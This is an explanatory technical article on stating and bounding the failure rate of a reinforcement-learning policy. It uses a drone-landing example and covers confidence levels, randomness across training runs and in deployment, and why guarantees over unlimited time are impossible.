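# Bounding the failure rate of a policy learned by reinforcement learning

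## What a failure-rate guarantee says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, without being told the correct action for each situation. After it acts, it receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action based on what the program observes. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Engineers have trained such networks to keep simulated humanoids on their feet, drive simulated cars and control real aerial robots.

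A policy learned by reinforcement learning rarely comes with a proof that it always works, but its makers can often give an upper bound on its failure rate, such as "at most one landing in a thousand fails". This statement doesn't specify which policy it covers, in what weather it holds, what counts as a failed landing, or how likely the bound is to be wrong.

### Policies, episodes and horizons

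The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward. An invented example is a small drone that has to land itself on a pad. Its state includes position, velocity, tilt, battery charge and the wind around it. An action is a set of thrust commands for the rotors, which the policy issues ten times a second. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action, since gusts make the outcome uncertain. The reward might be positive when the drone is standing on the pad, with deductions for the time and energy it uses.

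"Markov" means that the present state and action contain everything about the past that helps to predict what comes next. The engineer must define the state so that this holds. Bista gives the example of a robot that observes only its current camera image. Two identical images can go with different velocities, so the image alone is not enough. Methods that compute a failure bound from equations need a Markov state, but counting crashes in test flights does not.

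An episode is one run of the policy from a start state to an end, here one landing. The horizon $T$ is the number of steps over which failure counts, which for the drone is 200 steps, or 20 seconds. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard definitions of return and performance. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, and the performance of a policy is its expected return, the average over all the episodes it might produce. Most training algorithms try to increase this average.

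### Failure as a yes-or-no event

A failure rate starts from a different quantity. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, attach to each episode an indicator $c(X, Z)$ that equals 1 if the episode ends in catastrophe and 0 otherwise. $X$ is the start condition and $Z$ collects every other source of chance in the policy and its surroundings. The failure rate is the mean of the indicator,

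$$p = \mathbb{E}[c(X, Z)],$$

which is the probability that an episode of this policy fails when start conditions follow the stated distribution.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for testing policies that a vendor supplies as a sealed program, sets the failure indicator to count an episode as failed if it misses its goal or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget. With only one of these conditions, a useless or unsafe policy could have a low failure rate. A policy that ended every episode at once would break no safety rule, while one of the paper's policies for a simulated walking robot failed at its task in only 1.5% of 10,000 episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8% of them. The drone could likewise stay safe by hovering above the pad forever, so a landing that is incomplete after 200 steps has to count as a failure.

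A high average return is not enough to show that a policy rarely fails. Suppose a drone scores up to 100 for a successful landing, with points deducted for time and energy, and 0 for a crash. A cautious policy that scores 98.1 on each successful landing and crashes once in 1,000 attempts averages 98.0. So does a fast policy that scores 100 on each successful landing and crashes once in 50 attempts. Because no landing scores above 100 and every crash scores 0, an average of 98.0 does imply a crash rate of at most 2%. But showing a crash rate of at most 1 in 1,000 this way would require an average of at least 99.9, which even a policy that never crashes would miss if it loses more than 0.1 points by landing gently. If the drone keeps the points it collected before crashing, the average no longer limits the crash rate.

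One could instead make the crash penalty enormous. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which a single at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. Any policy that crashes more often than once in 100 million miles then has a negative expected return, but the average return measured in testing doesn't show this because a test drive of ordinary length contains no accident.

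An average can be far from the typical outcome, as a betting game in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) shows. Each round, a player who stakes everything gains 50% or loses 40% with equal chance, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. After two rounds, a stake of 1 becomes 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 or 0.36, with equal chance. The mean is about 1.10, but only one of the four outcomes is a gain, and over many rounds almost every player loses nearly everything. Policies trained on the game with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, bet less recklessly but still lost money.

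Measured failure rates show the same disconnection in less contrived settings. GS and colleagues tested four policies on a simulated robot that has to reach goals without running up too much safety cost, with slight noise on its actions:

| Training algorithm | Mean reward | Episodes that failed |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 27.0 | 12.1% |
| PPO | 26.5 | 10.9% |
| TRPO-Lag | 21.7 | 3.1% |
| PPO-Lag | 11.1 | 8.1% |

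TRPO is another standard algorithm, and the "Lag" versions penalise safety cost during training. In one case, accepting less reward made the policy more reliable, but PPO-Lag lost far more reward for a much smaller gain in reliability.

Designers can train for reliability directly. In *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a penalty on the variance of the return cut the probability of a mission loss from 12.9% to 7.5%, but also reduced the expected value by about a quarter. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) replaces the usual objective with the probability that the return exceeds a chosen threshold. Either change may well yield a better policy, but someone still has to establish its failure rate.

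### Two probabilities in one claim

A complete claim specifies the policy, the operating conditions and the horizon. It bounds the probability that the policy fails in that setting by at most $\varepsilon$, and the probability that the method used to derive this bound gives a wrong one by at most $\delta$.

The guarantee should state the operating conditions, meaning the range of situations for which the bound is claimed, because $p$ depends on them as well as on the policy. One of GS and colleagues' car policies failed in 19.5% of episodes on the standard obstacle layouts and in 90.9% on layouts with changes that they label "mild".

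The two probabilities describe different kinds of event. $\varepsilon$ is about landings. $\delta$ is about test campaigns. A campaign produces random data $D$, from which the method computes an upper confidence bound $U(D)$, and the requirement is

$$\Pr_D\big(p \le U(D)\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

If the whole campaign were repeated 1,000 times on the same drone with $\delta = 0.05$, we would expect at most about 50 of the campaigns to give a bound below the true failure rate. Someone who runs the campaign only once cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

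The policy passes if $U(D) \le \varepsilon$, which is stricter than requiring an observed failure rate below $\varepsilon$. GS and colleagues set the limit $\varepsilon$ at 5% and the confidence level $1 - \delta$ at 90%. One car policy failed in 4.60% of its 10,000 test episodes, but its upper bound was 5.10% after a correction for testing several conditions at once, so they rejected it.

"95% confidence" does not mean that 95% of landings succeed. Strictly, it also does not mean that $p$ has a 95% chance of lying below the bound, because $p$ is a fixed number, and a probability statement about it needs prior assumptions that this kind of method avoids. A policy can be unsafe even when $\delta$ is tiny. For example, an upper bound of one half on the failure rate, established at 99.9999% confidence, still allows the drone to fail half of its landings.

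Notation also varies between papers. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) uses $\delta$ for the confidence itself, so a good $\delta$ in that paper is close to 1. GS and colleagues write $p^\star$ for the quantity called $\varepsilon$ here.

### Claims that get mixed up

Most bounds apply to one fixed policy. GS and colleagues trained a single policy for each algorithm and environment, using one random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), and froze it before testing. The 3.1% in the table therefore applies to one network and is only a single sample of what TRPO-Lag produces in general. A claim about a training procedure, meaning the algorithm, settings and data source that produce a policy, has to cover the policies that other runs would produce, for instance "at least 95% of training runs yield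 a policy with $p \le \varepsilon$".

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a guarantee of this wider kind for the sequence of policies produced during training. If the initial policy satisfies the safety constraint, then with probability at least $1 - K\delta$ every policy up to the $K$-th update stays within a fixed margin of the constraint. Because $\delta$ applies to each update, 95% confidence over 1,000 updates requires $\delta = 0.00005$.

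The meaning of a bound also depends on whether it averages over start states or holds for the worst one. The $p$ of Uesato and colleagues is an average. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) instead bound the highest failure probability from any start state in a given region, or look for the start states from which the failure probability stays below a threshold. Suppose 99% of the drone's landings begin in calm air and fail once in 10,000, while 1% begin in strong gusts and fail once in 20. The average failure rate is about 6 in 10,000, which meets a target of 1 in 1,000 even though landings in strong gusts fail 50 times as often as the target allows. If gusty days become more common, the average rises and the earlier figure no longer applies. A worst-start bound still holds if its region already includes gusty starts, but for this drone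 it could be no lower than 1 in 20.

Units cause the largest numerical errors. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026), an allowance of $\varepsilon$ per step becomes a success probability of at least $(1 - \varepsilon)^K$ over $K$ steps. For the drone, a bound of 1 in 1,000 per step would permit a failure rate per landing of

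$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18.$$

To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 per landing, the bound per step has to be about 1 in 200,000. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) gives an example from computing infrastructure. If each test of a program has an independent 2% chance of hitting an infrastructure fault, 45.5% of runs with 30 tests hit at least one. The same arithmetic also applies across a fleet. Forty drones that each land ten times a day make 146,000 landings a year, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per landing means 146 expected failures a year.

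Finally, a bound can rest on test data or on a model of the environment. GS and colleagues only need to run the policy and record what happens. Bacci and Parker need the network itself, equations for how the environment changes, and a fault model, which in their experiments gives each action a 20% chance of executing twice. They derive an upper bound mathematically from these, so it doesn't depend on the luck of a test sample and has no $\delta$. But if the real actuators repeat 30% of actions, the proof doesn't apply to the real system. Test episodes in a simulator carry both risks, since the sample may be unrepresentative and the simulator may be wrong.

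### The drone's claim in full

For the drone, the target is $\varepsilon = 0.001$ with $\delta = 0.05$ and $T = 200$. The policy is one frozen network, identified by a checksum of its weights. Each landing starts from a hover 10 metres up, at a random point no more than 3 metres to the side of the pad's centre. The wind follows the site's records for days with a mean wind below 6 metres per second. A landing fails if the drone touches anything but the pad, comes down faster than 1 metre per second, tips over, or is not standing on the pad by step 200. The claim then reads:

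> Under these start and wind conditions, this network fails in at most 1 landing in 1,000, counted over at most 200 control steps per landing. The method used to calculate this bound gives a false bound in at most 5% of test campaigns.

The guarantee bounds a fixed policy's failure rate per landing, averaged over starting states and wind conditions. It does not cover a retrained network, a heavier payload or a day with stronger wind.

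Some safety tests cannot give such a guarantee. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A search that finds a failure shows that the policy can fail, but a search that finds none cannot be used to estimate or bound $p$ unless the tester knows how it sampled the operating conditions. The methods below all aim to estimate or bound $p$.

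| Method | What it needs | What kind of claim it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | Real or simulated episodes sampled from the operating conditions | Upper confidence bound on $p$ for a fixed policy, averaged over starts |
| Rare-event simulation | A simulator in which the tester can make hard conditions more frequent and correct for having done so | Estimate of a very small $p$, with statistical error, valid for the simulator |
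| Abstraction with model checking | The network, equations of the environment and fault probabilities | Upper bound for every start state in a region, over a fixed number of steps; no $\delta$, but only as good as the model |
| Certificate function | Equations of the environment, or sampled transitions | Bound for every start state in a region, sometimes with no time limit; $\delta$ enters if the check uses samples |
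| Training or logged data | Episodes from training, or records of another policy's actions and their probabilities | Confidence bound for a policy before its own test runs, or for the output of a training procedure |

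## Where the randomness comes from in training and in deployment

The claim about the drone covers one frozen network, produced by a training run that involved millions of random choices. A second run of the same program usually yields a policy that flies differently. Once the network is frozen, the wind, the sensors and other sources of chance determine whether a particular landing succeeds.

### Chance during training

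*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) identifies five sources of randomness that most deep reinforcement learning programs share: the network's initial weights, the policy's random actions during training, the environment, the selection of data for each update, and the arithmetic of the graphics processor (GPU). In larger projects, the draw of the training data and the timing of programs that collect data in parallel are also sources of randomness.

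A training run starts by filling the network with random weights, so two untrained drone policies already react differently to the same gust. The policy then has to explore, which means trying actions that it does not yet rate highly. In deep Q-learning, where the network estimates the future reward of each possible action, the program at first acts entirely at random and gradually shifts to the action with the highest estimate. One drone may happen to find a slow vertical descent early on, and another a diagonal approach that mostly works. The simulated environment adds more randomness because its gusts differ from one practice landing to the next.

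Deep Q-learning stores these experiences and repeatedly draws a small random sample of them, called a minibatch, to calculate the next change to the weights. The order of the minibatches affects the result because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. The underlying data are also a random sample. If the engineers simulate the weather from 50 recorded days, a different 50 days would give a different policy.

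Many copies of the simulator usually run at once to save time, and the learning program may use episodes in the order they arrive. That order depends on how busy each machine is, so it can change even when every random number generator starts from the same seed. Some systems also use one program to collect episodes and another to update the weights. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that the two programs can compute slightly different probabilities for the same output, and that training then optimises a different objective from the one its designers specified.

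Arithmetic is the least obvious source of randomness. Computers round after nearly every operation on fractional numbers, so the order of additions can affect the last digits of a sum. In standard double precision, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. A GPU may split a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in a pattern specific to the hardware, according to *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a training run that outsiders can audit. For some operations, the order also changes between executions. The differences are tiny, but *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial weights led to very different final models.

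Reinforcement learning is especially prone to magnifying small differences. In ordinary supervised learning, a network learns from labelled examples that stay the same whatever the network does. In reinforcement learning, a slight change in how the policy acts changes the experience it collects, which changes the next update and so the policy again. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect.

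Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared supervised and reinforcement learning by repeating each experiment 100 times. They measured the gap between the 95th and 5th percentile runs as a share of the score range. The gap was at most 5% in their supervised experiments. In reinforcement learning on 21 simulated control tasks, it averaged 33% for PPO and 25% for SAC, another common algorithm, near the end of training.

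### Switching on one source at a time

Nagarajan and colleagues wrote a version of deep Q-learning for the video game Breakout in which they could control every source of randomness, so that they could measure each one separately. They trained six groups of five networks for 20 million steps each. Nothing varied in one group, and a single source varied in each of the others. For most groups, they tested each network on 100 games from 100 different start positions, with exploration switched off so that any difference in score came from the networks. The relative spread in the table is the standard deviation of the final scores divided by their mean.

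| What varied between the five runs | Mean final score | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| Minibatch draws | 132.8 | 6.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 12.4% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 16.9% |
| The game itself | 29.0 | 37.7% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 43.6% |

When nothing varied, the five learning curves overlapped exactly. The five networks in the GPU group had the same initial weights and exploration seed and played a game without randomness, so they trained on identical experience for tens of thousands of steps. Eventually, rounding differences grew large enough to change which action a network ranked highest. The runs then diverged, and the spread reached 12.4% by the end of training.

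Five runs per group are too few to rank the sources of randomness. The effects of initial weights and exploration did not differ significantly in statistical tests, and the spread from minibatch draws rises from 6.7% to 21.5% when comparing the best network from each run instead of the last. The group with a random game also faced a harder task, because a quarter of the time the game repeated the previous action instead of using the chosen one. Still, GPU nondeterminism alone produced five different policies from the same training procedure.

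### How far apart the finished policies are

Newer studies measure the spread under ordinary conditions, with several sources of randomness active at once. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) trained 20 policies to reach any chosen cell of an 8-by-8 grid within 16 moves, using identical settings but different seeds. The grid and the finished policies were deterministic, so Dash could run every combination of start and goal and calculate the success rate exactly. It averaged 44%, but individual policies ranged from 26% to 67%. All of this variation came from training, so more testing could not have narrowed the range.

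The distribution of results can also have two peaks. When Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO 100 times to swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of the runs failed, and their scores clustered near zero. This cluster was more than one standard deviation from the mean. Reports that give only a mean and a standard deviation can therefore hide the runs that matter for safety.

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, looked for the origin of such runs. They retrained a large model that operates websites by clicking and typing, each time to correct one specific mistake. For each of three tasks, they collected three independent batches of training data and trained with eight seeds on each batch. They scored each run by the share of test screens on which the retrained model took the correct action. On the hardest task, clicking a small filter button on a job site, the choice of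 batch explained 48% of the variance in scores, the seed explained about 10%, and retesting the same model explained almost none.

Reseeding may affect performance more than the seed's small share of the variance suggests, because that share only reflects whether a seed does well or badly on all three batches. A seed that helps with one batch and hurts with another adds to the unexplained remainder, which made up about a third of the variance on this task.

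In a separate set of ten runs on the hardest task, three scored below 10%. Sahu and Pandey therefore estimate that a single run has about a 30% chance of failing this way, although the 95% confidence interval from ten runs is about 7% to 65%. When they drew subsamples from one batch of data instead of collecting fresh batches, none of 24 runs scored below 10%. A team that only resamples its existing data could easily mistake an unstable training procedure for a stable one.

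Large spreads across seeds are common but not universal. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports average variances across seeds of 0.001 to 0.006 for policies that learn to reach goals from a fixed dataset, or standard deviations of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. These policies don't explore during training, and every seed uses the same data, which may explain part of the difference. Even a standard deviation of 3 percentage points would be 30 times the drone's target of 0.1%.

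Because so much of the variation comes from training, comparing two training procedures takes many training runs. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two network designs with 30 seeds each to find a ball in a small grid world, then tested every trained network three times to separate luck in testing from real differences. For the better design, luck in testing accounted for only 16% of the variance between seeds. Detecting a true gap of 20 percentage points between the designs takes 3 seeds, a gap of 10 points takes 11, and a gap of 5 points takes 43. Testing each network three times instead of once reduces the seeds needed for the 5-point gap only to 36.

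Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives a standard formula for the number of training runs $m$ that each of two procedures needs:

$$m \approx \frac{2\sigma^2 (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the gain to be detected. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which Verma measured in training language models, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per procedure, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs required.

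These numbers are for comparing averages. A procedure with the better average can still occasionally produce a dangerous policy, and finding out how often requires counting the dangerous policies.

### Chance during deployment

After training, the weights no longer change, and $p$ depends on the sources of chance in this table.

| Source | How it affects a drone landing |
|---|---|
| Start state | The hover begins at a different point, with a different tilt or battery charge |
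| Dynamics | Gusts push the drone off its path |
| Sensor noise | The position estimate is off by a few centimetres |
| Actuator noise | A rotor delivers slightly more or less thrust than the policy requested |
| Faults | A sensor drops out or a motor stops |
| Delay | A command takes effect one or more steps late |
| Sampling of actions | The policy picks at random among several thrust commands |

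On physical machines, several of these sources act together, and holding the visible conditions fixed does not remove them. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested networks on a low-cost robot arm that had to put a green ball into a basket. The networks had learned by imitating a human operator, but testing them poses the same difficulty as in reinforcement learning. When Cowling tested a network twice on the same ten arrangements of balls, the two results differed by 2 successes out of 10 on average. Five networks of one type also started to move more often in bright light (16 of 50 episodes) than in dim light (2 of 50).

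Faults and delays are easy to leave out of a simulator. In *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Lynnerup, Nolling and colleagues (2019) describe an industrial robot arm that stopped every four runs because its control software lost a connection. They never found the cause, so they restarted the controller after each trial. If restarts are not part of normal operation, results from such trials do not cover this fault. Real test flights include faults without anyone having to model them, but a rare fault may not occur during the whole campaign.

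The engineer controls whether actions are sampled. Many training algorithms produce a policy that assigns a probability to each action. In deployment, the drone can either draw an action according to these probabilities or always take the most likely one. These are different policies with different failure rates, so the test flights have to use the same setting as the real ones.

Random action choices can also change the verdict on whether a network has learned its task. Reveron-Fonseca judged each training run with a yes-or-no rule, and replaying the saved networks with new random action choices changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 runs of the better design. GPU arithmetic can again be a source of randomness in deployment. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* implies that if a shared server computes actions for many robots, the number of requests it handles together can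 alter the rounding and occasionally change which action is chosen.

More test episodes reduce the uncertainty from all these sources. For two fixed language-model agents, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 repeated runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference about 36. These runs require no retraining, but estimating the spread between training runs requires training more policies.

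### The failure rate of a training procedure

Let $\omega$ stand for everything that chance decides in a training run, and $p(\omega)$ for the failure rate of the resulting policy. The failure rate of the training procedure is the average over all the policies it may produce:

$$\bar p = \mathbb{E}_\omega[p(\omega)].$$

This is the probability that a newly trained policy fails on its first landing.

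Suppose that nine out of ten training runs produce a drone policy that fails in 0.1% of landings, which just meets the target, and that one in ten produces a policy that fails in 30%. The average is

$$\bar p = 0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.0309,$$

or about 3.1%. A team that trains once has a 90% chance of getting a good policy. Its test flights will then show a failure rate near 0.1%, and this is correct for the network it tested. As a statement about the training procedure it is too low by a factor of about 30.

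The average is also incomplete, because it doesn't show what share of the trained policies are usable. The procedure in the example produces a usable policy nine times out of ten. A procedure whose policies all fail in 3.1% of landings has practically the same $\bar p$ but never produces one. The share of usable policies matters more to a team that tests each network before use, while the average matters more to someone who deploys newly trained networks without testing each one.

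Training ten policies and flying each 1,000 times gives 10,000 landings, but these are not 10,000 independent trials of the procedure. All the landings of one policy share the same $\omega$. If $\hat p$ is the observed failure rate over $m$ policies with $n$ episodes each, its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_\omega(p(\omega))}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}_\omega[p(\omega)(1 - p(\omega))]}{mn}.$$

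The term with $m$ alone in the denominator comes from randomness in training, and more landings per policy do not shrink it. In the example, the standard deviation of $\hat p$ is about 2.8 percentage points, and nearly all of that comes from randomness in training. With 10,000 separately trained policies that each land once, the standard deviation would be 0.17 points. The ten policies with 1,000 landings each give only about as much information about $\bar p$ as 37 separately trained policies with one landing each.

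Treating the landings as independent invalidates the stated confidence level. There is a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that all ten policies are good. In that case the campaign records about 10 failures in 10,000 landings, which gives a 95% upper bound of around 0.17%, although the true value of $\bar p$ is 3.1%. The method therefore gives a false bound in more than a third of campaigns, when it should do so in at most 5%.

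The better approach is to treat each training run as one trial and count the bad ones. If the true share of bad runs is $q$, then ten independent runs contain no bad one with probability $(1 - q)^{10}$. This probability falls to 5% at

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

After ten good runs in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the fraction of bad runs is therefore still 26%. (The section on test runs derives this kind of bound.) If the bad policies fail in 30% of landings, as in the example, $\bar p$ could still be almost 8%. Showing with the same confidence that at most 10% of runs are bad takes 29 runs without a bad one, and showing that at most 5% are bad takes 59.

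Recognising a very bad policy takes comparatively few tests. A policy that fails in 30% of landings has only about a 1 in 44,000 chance of completing 30 test landings without a failure. One that fails in 0.5% of landings also misses the target, but would probably complete all 30 without a failure. The engineer has to decide before the campaign what counts as a bad policy, and then run enough test landings on each policy to recognise a bad one.

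An estimate of how often a training procedure yields a bad policy also has to include the failed runs. Lynnerup and colleagues trained a robot arm ten times with one PPO configuration, and one run failed for reasons they could not identify. They assumed it was an outlier and excluded it from their statistics. They were comparing average performance, but excluding that run from an estimate of how often training goes wrong would discard the most informative of the ten.

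### What a fixed seed does and does not do

Fixing the seed does not remove all the randomness. A seed fixes only the sequence of random numbers that a program uses, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out, and the result also depends on everything else that can vary.

Sometimes this is enough to repeat a training run exactly. Reveron-Fonseca repeated six training runs on the same laptop processor and got identical weights down to the last bit. Changing the machine can change the result. Nagarajan and colleagues ran their deterministic program on two computers with different GPUs, operating systems and software libraries. Each computer reproduced its own learning curve exactly, but the two curves differed.

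Training on a physical robot is even harder to repeat. Lynnerup and colleagues trained a real robot arm ten times with the same seed and settings. The first seven runs were similar and the last three diverged, possibly because sensor readings arrived late. In a simulator that used the same robot controller, all ten runs stayed close together.

Even an exact repetition of training, with the same seed, code, data and hardware, only reproduces the same policy. If seed 7 produces the drone policy that crashes in 30% of landings, it will do so every time. If it produces a good policy, the engineer can recover the exact network for debugging or an audit. But after a software update or an extra day of wind data, seed 7 may produce an entirely different network, and the old network's test results do not apply to the new one. The claim about the drone therefore identifies the network by a checksum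 of its weights, not by its seed.

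## Why success usually cannot be guaranteed with certainty

Freezing the drone's network fixes which policy the claim covers, but that policy may still fail. Test flights alone can never rule out failure. Certainty that it won't fail requires assumptions about the environment that may not hold.

### Small risks accumulate

Suppose that at every step the drone has a probability of at least $q$ of failing, given that it has not failed already. It then survives $T$ steps with probability at most $(1-q)^T$, so

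$$\Pr(\text{failure within } T \text{ steps}) \ge 1 - (1 - q)^T.$$

The steps do not have to be independent, because each factor in the product is conditional on survival up to that point. With $q = 10^{-6}$, the minimum failure probability is 0.02% over one 200-step landing and 63% over a million steps, which is 5,000 landings or about 28 hours of flight.

Whether every step carries such a minimum risk depends on the disturbances. Engineers often model wind with Gaussian noise, the familiar bell curve, which has no largest value. Let $x$ be the drone's sideways distance from the pad's centre in metres. Suppose that the policy halves this distance at each step while the wind adds a random push $d$:

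$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + d_t.$$

The drone has to stay within 2 metres of the centre line. If the pushes are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, a drone exactly at the centre leaves this corridor only if a push exceeds 2 metres, which happens with probability about $1.2 \times 10^{-15}$. The risk is higher anywhere else in the corridor, so every step carries at least this risk, and the drone eventually leaves with probability 1. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that the same holds for any bounded safe region under unbounded disturbances, and therefore bounds the probability of leaving within a fixed number of steps.

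A failure that is certain to happen eventually can still take a very long time. If this drone starts at the centre of the corridor and hovers continuously for a year, its chance of leaving the corridor is at most about 0.13%. Accumulation rules out guaranteed success over unlimited time, but the failure rate over 200 steps can still be tiny.

The argument also requires the risk to stay above some fixed level greater than zero. If the risk were 1 in 1,000 on the first day and halved each day after, the total risk would never exceed 2 in 1,000. A learner that becomes steadily more careful might achieve this, but a frozen policy in unchanging conditions has no obvious way to do so. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) cites constant risk at every step as a reason that guarantees over infinite time are impossible.

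### Rare events that the data miss

Suppose a drone's motor controller resets in one of every 10,000 landings on average, and each reset makes the drone fall. Test landings may not distinguish this drone from one whose controller always works. If each landing independently has probability $q$ of a reset, the probability of no reset in $n$ landings is $(1-q)^n$. With $q = 10^{-4}$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this is about 37%.

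When no reset occurs, the flight records cannot be used to tell the faulty world from the sound one, so any analysis based only on those records must reach the same conclusion in both. If that conclusion is that the drone never fails, it will be wrong in 37% of test campaigns in the faulty world.

More test flights do not remove the problem. After a million landings without a failure, the same calculation applies to a fault that occurs once in a million landings. Test flights without a failure can support a small upper bound on $p$, but they cannot support $p = 0$. The section on test runs calculates how many flights a given bound requires.

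Data requirements also grow when a policy has to meet a risk limit exactly and has little room to spare. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) considers learners that must return a policy within the limit, with no tolerance, at least two times out of three. In the hardest environments, they need at least

$$c\,\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2}$$

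sampled transitions. Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight, $\rho$ measures the spare margin and $c$ is a constant. Halving the margin quadruples this minimum, so no fixed amount of data is enough for every margin.

The two-worlds argument works only if both worlds are possible. An engineer who inspects the controller's circuit and shows that it cannot reset has ruled out the faulty world without any flights, but has done so using information from outside the flight records.

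### Goals without a time limit

Overlooking a very rare event does little harm over a fixed horizon, because the event seldom happens before the episode ends, but without a time limit the same event can decide the outcome. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that this limits the guarantees any reinforcement learning algorithm can provide.

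A policy's goal can be written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about an entire sequence of states, such as "the drone never hits a tree" or "the drone eventually lands". A goal has a finite horizon if there is a fixed number of steps after which it is always settled whether the policy has met it. For example, "land within 200 steps" has a finite horizon.

This guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses a tolerance and a value of $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of success is within the tolerance of the best achievable. It must do so in every environment with finitely many states. The amount of data it uses may depend only on the tolerance, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, and may grow no faster than a polynomial. According to the theorem, such an algorithm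 exists for a goal in temporal logic if and only if the goal has a finite horizon.

The proof uses two environments. In the drone example, the drone hovers and can choose command A or command B. Either command usually leaves it hovering, but with probability $q$ it moves. In the first environment, A then takes it to the pad and B takes it into a tree, and it stays there permanently in both cases. In the second, the effects are swapped. A policy that always picks the right command eventually lands the drone with probability 1.

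Until the drone moves for the first time, the data look the same in both environments. Any policy's chances of landing in the two environments add up to 1, so for any tolerance below one half, it can be good enough in only one of them. An algorithm that has not yet seen the drone move therefore has at least a 50% chance of returning a bad policy in one of the two. Since $N$ samples contain no movement with probability at least $(1-q)^N$, the guarantee requires

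$$\tfrac12 (1-q)^N \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \ge \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 23,000 samples if $q = 10^{-4}$ and 2.3 million if $q = 10^{-6}$. The algorithm doesn't know $q$, so no number of samples chosen in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues extend the construction to every temporal-logic goal without a finite horizon. They also ran existing learning algorithms on the simple pair, with $q$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $q$ fell.

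A limit of 200 steps removes the difficulty. If $q = 10^{-6}$, even the right command lands the drone in time with a probability of only 0.0002, so choosing the wrong one lowers the probability of success by at most that much. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, explain that, in general, small changes in transition probabilities have only a small effect on the value of a finite-horizon goal but can have a large effect when there is no time limit. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends the positive result to goals whose value can be determined to any desired accuracy from a finite initial part of a run.

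Extra knowledge about the environment can restore the guarantee for goals without a time limit. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) assumes a known lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. If this bound is 1 in 10,000, a possible outcome has at most a 1% chance of never appearing in 46,050 tries of the same action. On realistic benchmarks, the paper's algorithm often gave reasonably precise results within minutes, whereas an earlier method could need longer than the age of the universe for a system with 12 states.

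Such a bound is plausible for chemical reactions, where scientists typically know limits on the reaction rates. It is much harder to justify for a drone, because wind varies continuously, which leaves no natural list of separate transitions, and because few engineers could name a minimum probability for the rarest electronic fault.

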